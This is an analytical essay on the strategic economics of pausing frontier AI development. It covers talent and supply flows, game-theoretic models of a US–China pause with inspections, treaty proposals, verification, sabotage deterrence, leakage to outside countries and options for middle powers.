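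Pay in 2025 suggests that AI companies place a very high value on hiring from one another. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a few senior people received offers that large. In the same month Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence team. OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale. In July, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. These sums do not show that hiring from a rival is worth twice as much as hiring an outsider, because the buyers were also paying for technology, leadership and a share of a business.

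People also move back to labs they left. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former colleagues. One co-founder left for Meta that October, and in January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. The investment firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through public profiles, found in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Part of that difference may reflect how fast Anthropic was hiring.

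Movement between countries is slower, and governments have more control over it. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still working there in 2025. Fewer researchers may come in future. In September 2025 the American government set a $100,000 charge on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that China had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

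China also depends less on people who trained abroad than it once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Those who returned took their American training with them, but their American employers and teachers kept that knowledge too. Visa rules can therefore slow the spread of knowledge, but they can't take back what has already spread.

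### Effects on speed, the gap and a pause

A supply can help sustain a pause in AI development if outsiders can see how rivals use it and rivals cannot quickly get more. Electricity only partly meets these conditions. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, and a grid operator can measure its consumption, but neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. The IEA notes that both training and serving customers cause large, rapid swings in power use.

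Skilled people are the hardest supply to monitor, although secrets are harder to keep when they change employers. A company that secretly breaks a pause has to trust every researcher who might later join a rival to keep quiet. The table's last column is an inference from these properties and from the models described earlier, none of which compares all four supplies.

| Supply | Speed | Gap between rivals | Ease of a pause |
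|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital** | Raises it until chips or power run out, then mostly raises their prices | Narrows it if laggards get the money, widens it if the leader does | Harder, because investors expect growth and money moves quickly |
| **Chips** | Limit it while output is fixed | Depends on whom the seller favours | Easier while few companies make them, harder once rivals hold large stocks |
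| **Energy** | Limits it where grids are full; hosts with spare power loosen the limit | Favours whoever gets connected first | Somewhat easier, since large sites are visible, though their use is not |
| **People** | Speed up the company that hires them, and may slow the one they leave | Usually narrow it, unless the leader outbids everyone | Harder to enforce, since nobody can take knowledge back, but secret research is more likely to come out |

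## A pause agreement between two leading powers

Two states that want to pause AI development face a harder problem than the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, because each state could secretly continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks when an agreement could hold despite the temptation to cheat. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind it. Under the agreement, both stop research that makes AI more capable and continue safety research. The pause starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is also where Gan's model of competing labs begins.

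The leader could pause alone for a while. In Gan's calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's ideas. The follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that has paused. A 12-month pause lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 per cent if both countries do.

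The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. The probability of catastrophe is 7 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36 months. But these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the danger lasts until the other country also completes its development, the probability after a joint pause of 24 months is still 79 per cent.

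### Four payoffs

Each government chooses to pause or advance. It values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half of the control, so survival is worth 3 in total. A government's payoff is the chance of survival times the value of surviving, minus costs.

| A country's choice | Chance of survival | Value of surviving | Costs | Payoff |
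|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances in secret while its rival pauses | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and each receives a payoff of 1.0. Gan invented the numbers and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

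An agreement adds inspections, which detect cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month. Each country pays 27 × *m* for them in advance. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and both return to the race, with a payoff of 1.0 each. If they discover it too late, the cheating country gets 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because racing gives a higher payoff than waiting, 1.0 against 0.6.

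### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

The response window, *w*, is the number of months a country has to answer a secret advance before it loses its position. The condition for a workable agreement follows in four steps:

1. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*. Cheating is then worth 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*), and complying is worth 2.5. Cheating stops paying once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent.
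2. If findings arrive at random, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). It reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383, so deterrence needs *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*.
3. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than the race. Each will pay for inspections only while 27 × *m* is at most 1.5, so *m* can be at most 0.0556.
4. The first limit must not exceed the second. This requires 0.383/*w* ≤ 0.0556, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

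In general, if C is the payoff for cooperating, T for a successful secret advance, R for the race, and η the cost of one unit of inspection, the condition is

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / *w* ≤ (C − R)/η.

When the countries differ, the more demanding requirement for deterrence and the lower willingness to pay decide the outcome.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a detection rate of 0.032 a month is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project at that rate, but a cheat has so much to lose that even this risk is a deterrent. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that figure to 10 per cent would take six times as much inspection, more than three times what either country would pay for.

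Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed, because if each expects the other to cheat, each does better by racing than by complying. The model therefore shows when cooperation is possible, but not that governments would choose it.

### A window that shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. In Gan's model, research speed doubles when computing power quadruples. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The gap in capability stays the same, but the follower could close it faster.

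| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them. At month 24, each country would have to spend 1.8 on inspections to protect a gain of 1.5.

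A fixed standard for inspectors also becomes inadequate as the pause goes on. Finding a secret project within ten months is soon enough at the start, but too late a year into the pause, because by then the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
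| A country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |
| The countries are level, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never starts |
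| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. A rival that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so that date does not mark a breakdown of the agreement.

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable. If the follower matches the leader's safety research during a 36-month pause, the simulated risk of catastrophe falls by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the payoff table, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for inspections, and a window of 5.44 months is enough.

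When rivals are similar in strength, there is less time to detect a secret project. A follower that has the leader's computing power but is six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. If the two countries are level, a secret project is ahead from its first day, so the window depends on how long a lead must be to decide the contest. Cheaper inspections can make an agreement possible. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so even a follower with equal computing power could join a pause.

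The follower must also have enough to gain from cooperating. If the leader expected to get 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

### Weak points in the example

In Gan's game, a country counts as beaten once its rival passes its frozen level of capability. The rest of the model does not support that assumption. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, but the leader would restart and still finish first, in month 39.6. The follower's secret advance matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance to attack or coerce the leader.

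The risks in the payoff table are also much lower than those in Gan's simulations, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level, a leader that discovered a secret project would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers that risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

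In a milder version of Gan's simulations, a race between the two countries carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat to respond to cheating is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. Greater fear of AI raises the value of a pause, but it can also make a country unwilling to respond to cheating, so it does not always make an agreement easier.

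The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race that nobody wanted, and repeated renewals of the agreement, which could give both sides more reason to comply.

### Plan A and the treaty draft

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. As Gan summarises it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train new models only in audited clusters.

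*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, reports that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Those sums look small beside the cost of the data centres. They cannot be compared directly with Gan's inspection costs, which are measured in units of national payoff.

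The plan would also counter the shrinking window by having the countries destroy the computing power they had added since the deal began if it broke down. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they could build the centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. In Gan's model, removing the added chips would return the window to 12 months. The measure would not work against a country that had hidden enough chips or disabled the switches.

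Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further. Their treaty draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the governing council, and the treaty would set these limits:

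- a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model;
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations;
- monitored sites for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025;
- a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

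The draft bans research because better algorithms undermine limits on computing power. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run just below the monitoring threshold could match a banned one after a little over four years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that left the treaty could build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. If governments also dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this because they wanted to preserve the safe uses of today's AI and thought a looser treaty was more politically viable. Their choice leaves less time to respond if a country withdraws, and Gan's model depends on how much time there is.

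### Verifying limits on research

Training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which is why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Research is much harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the treaty draft would not require such clusters to be monitored.

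Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable systems eventually need more chips. There are also few of these researchers, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which governments already use elsewhere. Rewards for whistleblowers could follow an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Full-time inspectors could work inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site at short notice, although no country has yet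 used that right.

AI systems may soon do most AI research. This would make secret projects harder to find, since a country could copy its AI researchers and run small AI systems on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they can lawfully monitor people.

In Gan's terms, a measure is useful if it produces more findings for the same money or gives the other country more time to respond. Scher's catalogue lacks the numbers needed to tell which measures would do either. Gan's single rate of discovery also does not distinguish between a large secret data centre and a small secret research group.

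### How a pause ends

A country might leave an agreement because the danger has passed or because it no longer wants to be bound. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None gives specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead describe how a single country can withdraw.

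Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. In Gan's example, a country that needs two months to restart loses eight months of workable agreement, so notice would help if a country withdrew openly, but not if it withdrew in secret.

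A fixed end date would let companies spend the pause preparing to speed ahead when it ends, but it also weakens the temptation to cheat. By Gan's numbers, a pause of just under 26 months could hold throughout. A follower that started cheating after month 18.9 would at first need almost seven months to catch up, and the leader would restart before then. The follower would still narrow the gap, which the game does not count. The temptation to cheat would also return if the countries extended the pause.

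### Sabotage as an alternative

Instead of signing a treaty, each power could threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, by corrupting its training runs, hacking its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. This approach is based on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

Gan does not include sabotage, but the payoffs show how it could help. Suppose sabotage left a side caught cheating with a payoff of 0 instead of the 1.0 it gets from a race. Cheating would then stop being worthwhile at a 22 per cent chance of discovery instead of 32 per cent. A window of 4.4 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until about month 31. This requires the threat to be believable, the sabotage to succeed, and inspectors or spies to discover the project in time, so verification would still be needed.

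Root's model gives reasons to doubt that such threats would keep the peace. The rivalry became less stable when Root added decisive new weapons, repeated encounters or the option of striking first. Repetition often helps players cooperate in other games, so its effect depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, but also list preventive war among the dangers of a race, especially if a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

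An agreement can also include sabotage. Plan A's kill switches are a form of sabotage that both sides accept beforehand, so using one should be less likely to start a war than a surprise attack would be. The treaty draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions but would let members disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

### The case against an agreement

Sceptics doubt that inspectors would find a determined cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success. With Gan's payoffs, a country that cheated at such odds, and ended up in a race if it failed, would expect a payoff of 1.22, far less than the 2.5 it gets from complying. One reader of the group's blog replied that China could gain by slowing America down, even if its own covert project failed.

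That objection is strongest if failure carries no penalty. If a failed project left the pause in place, a 10 per cent chance of success would raise the cheat's expected payoff to 2.57 before subtracting the project's cost, slightly above the 2.5 from keeping the pause. An agreement therefore needs to penalise failed attempts as well as make success unlikely. *Additional research for Plan A* also says that the plan's developers disagreed about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

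Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. Gan's inspection cost includes only resources and leaves out this danger, which would make an agreement harder to reach than the example suggests. One of Scher's proposals might reduce this danger. An AI system could review a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Both countries would have to trust that the system was competent and that nobody had tampered with it.

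A pause might also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, and that systems able to solve them may already be dangerous. Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates at the same rate however capable the systems are. If it accumulated more slowly during a pause, cooperation would reduce the risk less and be worth less to both countries.

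Others, including critics of Plan A in Semafor's coverage, reject the premise that superintelligence is so dangerous. Gan's results show that the size of this risk matters a great deal.

The most immediate objection is political. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments lack the will to adopt their treaty, and propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions as concern grows.

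### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Neither government has publicly committed to a pause. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls for Washington to slow AI development and said that the United States was ahead of China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He was responding to a debate started by Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Amodei had written that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

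Under the essay's proposals, Washington would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

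Gan's model helps explain why combining a slowdown with chip controls is difficult. Controls that slow the follower's research give the leader more time to respond to cheating, so they can make an agreement last longer. But if the controls also improve the leader's chance of winning a race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. Gan does not calculate which effect is larger.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's announcement used "AI". Neither announcement mentions limits on training, declarations of computing power or inspections.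 An incident channel could help two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal a secret project.

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments" from the summit. Trump said he would not change the regulation of advanced AI, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China later described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced that the dialogue had begun.

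Some senior Chinese advisers openly oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Although Gao only advises the government, his remark suggests that an American proposal to pause would meet resistance in Beijing as well as Washington.

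## What rivals and suppliers outside the agreement do to a pause

Even if the United States and China agreed to pause, other countries could keep developing AI, and chip makers, investors and energy-rich states could profit by helping them. A third country could also join the agreement, but that would create other problems.

### Who joins and who stays out

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, developed a test of whether a cartel will last. A group has *internal stability* if no member would gain by leaving, and *external stability* if no outsider would gain by joining. A cartel can pass both tests and still leave many firms outside, because outsiders enjoy the higher price without cutting their own output. *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements* extends the test to groups that contain both suppliers and their customers, as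 a pause would if chip-making countries joined it.

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In both of its models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. A simpler model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) helps to show why. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that cooperates gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself.

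- If three cooperate, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. Nobody leaves.
- A fourth country would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it gets 3 by staying out. Nobody joins.

The three members and seven outsiders gain 22.5 in total, while full cooperation would bring 75. If the cost rises to 9.5, all ten countries join, because any departure would end the agreement, but they gain only 5 in total. Countries can therefore sustain either a small agreement or a large one that achieves little.

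*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), compares this theory with real treaties. The 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals had only four signatories, any of which could end it if another broke the rules and they could not agree on a remedy. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but it may have changed less than its membership suggests, because a US government study estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion by carrying out its obligations alone, at a cost of $21 billion. A short AI pause could have the same weakness, since in Gan's calibration a 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a pause by the leader alone.

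Barrett's result depends on assumptions that may not fit AI. In the 1998 model, all countries are alike and each one's cooperation adds the same benefit. But only a few countries could build the most advanced AI systems, and a single racer could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. If one departure makes a pause worthless, the others have good reason to stop pausing too, and that threat can hold a larger group together even when there is much to gain from cooperating. Members can also penalize countries that stay out. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, while the Kyoto climate agreement had no such deterrent.

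A treaty could also require less of its members. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that if members cooperate only partly, a small group can grow into a large one. A pause that allowed some frontier research might likewise attract more countries, but it would protect them less.

### A third member

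A third strong rival would make Gan's agreement harder to sustain, even if that rival joined. Gan models only two countries, but the payoffs are easy to extend to three. Suppose the third country is as strong as the other two, each country expects a third of the control over advanced AI instead of half, and the risks and costs stay the same.

| | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if all pause | 2.5 | 1.9 |
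| Payoff for advancing alone in secret | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Payoff if all race | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating | 32% | 50% |
| Shortest workable response window | 6.9 months | 14.4 months |

The prize for cheating is as large as before, but each country's share from cooperating is smaller. The response window in Gan's main example starts at 12 months and then shrinks, so this agreement could never begin. The threat to restart also becomes doubtful, because a member that discovered cheating would get 0.6 whether it raced or kept waiting. Cheaper inspections would help with the first problem but not the second.

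### Cheaper supplies for outsiders

If the third country stays outside the agreement, it may find supplies easier to buy. Climate economists call a similar problem leakage. When one country burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) defines the leakage rate as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall at home.

The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose outsiders buy a share θ of all chips, and the leaders reduce their purchases slightly. Let η be the percentage by which outsiders' purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, and σ the percentage by which production falls. (Gan used η for the cost of inspections, which has nothing to do with this.)

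1. If the price falls by p per cent, outsiders buy ηp per cent more. This equals θηp per cent of the whole market.
2. Producers make σp per cent less.
3. Together, these two changes must equal the leaders' cut, which is therefore (σ + θη)p per cent of the market.
4. The share of the cut that leaks to outsiders is

θη / (σ + θη).

Suppose η is 1 and the leaders buy 80 of every 100 chips while outsiders buy the other 20, so θ is 0.2. The leaders then cut their purchases by 6 chips.

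| How strongly supply responds | Fall in price | Fall in production | Extra chips for outsiders | Share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 5% | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| σ = 0.1 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 67% |

Böhringer and Rosendahl find the same pattern in fuel markets, where leakage is lower when supply is more responsive to price and higher when demand is more responsive.

The formula holds only for small cuts. If the leaders stopped buying altogether, and σ and η stayed the same at every price, the leaked share would be 31 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second, where outsiders would end up with 86 chips instead of 20.

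Leakage is probably worst for chips in the first year or two. A chipmaker has reason to keep a finished factory producing while the price covers its running costs, and AI chips have few other uses. Investors can put their money into other industries, so less of the capital that the leaders give up should reach their AI rivals. Electricity also has many other users, and spare power in Texas helps a foreign developer only if the developer can rent a data centre there.

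A pause on research need not reduce demand for chips. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so it does not cause leakage by making chips cheaper for outsiders. But the growing stock of chips leaves each country less time to respond to the other. If both countries also stopped buying chips, they would have more time to respond, but outsiders could buy chips more cheaply.

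Leakage can also occur through customers. If the paused companies' products stop improving, buyers may switch to an outsider, whose extra revenue can pay for more research. In climate policy, polluting industries similarly lose business to foreign competitors, and Böhringer and Rosendahl find that this reinforces the leakage that occurs through fuel prices.

### What a supplier gains by undermining a pause

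In the share contest with a prize of 100, three companies spend a total of 67. If Alder and Birch pause but Cedar does not, Cedar can win by spending almost nothing, and the supplier loses nearly all of its sales. If the supplier brings a fourth company, Elm, into the race, Cedar and Elm spend a total of 50. The supplier would pay up to 50, minus the cost of producing what it sells them, to get Elm started. If the new race led Alder and Birch to end their pause, the four companies would spend 75 in total, more than the three spent before the agreement.

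Nvidia may already have a similar motive, because it benefits from having many customers. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) considers how allied countries could build their own frontier laboratory despite American opposition. The essay treats Nvidia's interest in selling to such a project, combined with Nvidia's influence in Washington, as the project's strongest asset in getting chips.

Not every supplier would want to help an outsider. If Alder and Birch used their chips to serve more customers during the pause, the chip maker might lose few sales. An investor with large stakes in Alder and Birch could lose money if Cedar overtook them. A catastrophe caused by Cedar would also harm its suppliers.

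### Cheating through a third country

A member of the agreement could also cheat with an outsider's help. A company in a member country could secretly pay a firm in a country outside the agreement for the use of a data centre there. Its researchers could run experiments over the internet from their own country, or move abroad. The finished model is a set of files, which the company could copy back or use remotely. An audit of data centres in the member country would find nothing unusual.

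MIRI, the institute behind the treaty draft, warns that such arrangements could destroy trust between members. No country has agreed to a pause, so there is no evidence of how often this would happen, but Gan's payoffs suggest that it could be tempting. If inspectors made discoveries abroad at a quarter of the usual rate, the chance of catching a secret project in time would fall from 32 to 9 per cent at the start of the pause. A cheating country would then expect a payoff of 3.0 instead of the 2.5 it gets from complying, so it would be willing to give the host country up to the difference of 0.5 for its help.

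The treaty draft tries to prevent this by requiring members to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. It also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and funding for former AI developers to do safer work. These measures would discourage many people, but inspectors would still need information from inside the host country.

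A country that hosts large data centres could instead profit from openness. Tran argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, technologically capable middle powers can gain influence as brokers, because authority shifts towards whoever controls audits and certification. The host could therefore offer a trusted place for inspections, or it could sell secrecy to a party breaking the agreement. A single secret deal might earn it more, but discovery would ruin its reputation as an inspection site.

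### How quickly an outsider could catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". It is unclear how much longer that developer would need to reach superintelligence.

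An outsider that relies on the leaders' ideas could take longer, as the follower does in the two-country pause. If a share s of its progress comes from those ideas, and its own research proceeds at a steady speed, Gan's formulas give

catch-up time = lag × [−ln(1 − s) / s].

An outsider 24 months behind would need about 33 months to catch up if half of its progress came from the leaders' ideas, and 48 months if 80 per cent did. Cheaper chips would shorten these times. In the earlier example where outsiders went from 20 chips to 86, their own research would become about twice as fast in Gan's model, cutting the 48 months to about 32.

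An outsider can weaken the agreement before catching up, because its progress may make members doubt that pausing is worthwhile. If an outsider overtook both leaders before either could restart, each would get the low payoff of a country that waits while its rival advances. Once the leaders have paid for inspections at the start of Gan's pause, they prefer pausing to racing only if the chance of being overtaken this way is below about a third. They would tolerate more risk if they knew they could restart in time.

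Finke suggests that an outsider's progress might give members a legal reason to leave the agreement. International law allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under narrow conditions. Finke thinks this rule could apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

### Is money enough?

Leicht puts the cost of a new frontier laboratory at roughly $500 billion over four years. The most likely founders would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. More than half of the money would go on about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $65 billion would pay for staff, including luring researchers away from American companies, and $80 billion would go towards limiting political opposition at home. If everything went well, the laboratory might release a frontier model within two years of launch.

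Leicht calls these figures rough guesses and expects that no such laboratory will be built. Washington could block chip exports or offer individual members a better deal to leave. American companies could refuse to sell the AI coding agents that the laboratory would need until it had built its own. Huxiu similarly notes that money cannot quickly solve the Gulf states' shortages of water, chips and skilled people.

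Existing efforts are far smaller than Leicht's. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the European Union's tender for up to seven large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even a well-funded national project could depend on American export policy.

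A pause would remove some of these obstacles. The frontier would stop advancing, chips might become cheaper, and researchers who could no longer do their old work might be easier to hire. MIRI warns that even a few such researchers could greatly strengthen a project outside the agreement. But Washington and Beijing would both have reason to stop such a project, whereas now an outsider refused help by one can sometimes turn to the other.

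### Whether fear would restrain outsiders

An outsider may decide not to race if it expects a catastrophe to harm it too. Tan finds that fear of catastrophe does not slow a race already under way, because each state assumes its rival will go ahead anyway. But if both leaders have paused and only one outsider could replace them, that outsider can prevent the catastrophe by holding back.

In Tan's example, a lone state would wait until the technology was worth three times as much as two racing states would require. Only the lone state would become more cautious if the possible loss grew. A supplier that helps a second outsider enter the race could therefore remove most of the restraint that comes from fear.

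This argument assumes that the outsider believes in the danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) expects that threats will fail to deter some governments and companies, because they will not believe in the danger or will find the promised wealth and power too attractive. It compares a pause to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Those allies could all see their enemy, while governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The essay accepts that the threat may not yet be clear enough.

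### Proposals for middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have substantial wealth or technology but cannot match the United States or China. Most recent proposals aim to protect them from dependence on the two leaders rather than to sustain a pause. That dependence became more obvious in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for everyone.

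Brookings recommends that middle powers share the most expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results. These countries would focus on hospitals, power grids, factories and other places where buyers care about security and legal control as well as price. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also argues for national strategies that let countries develop and use AI in line with their own interests. The research group Forethought advises middle powers against building frontier AI, because catching up with the United States would be very hard. It suggests they secure access to American systems and build factories, robots and chips that would remain valuable alongside powerful AI.

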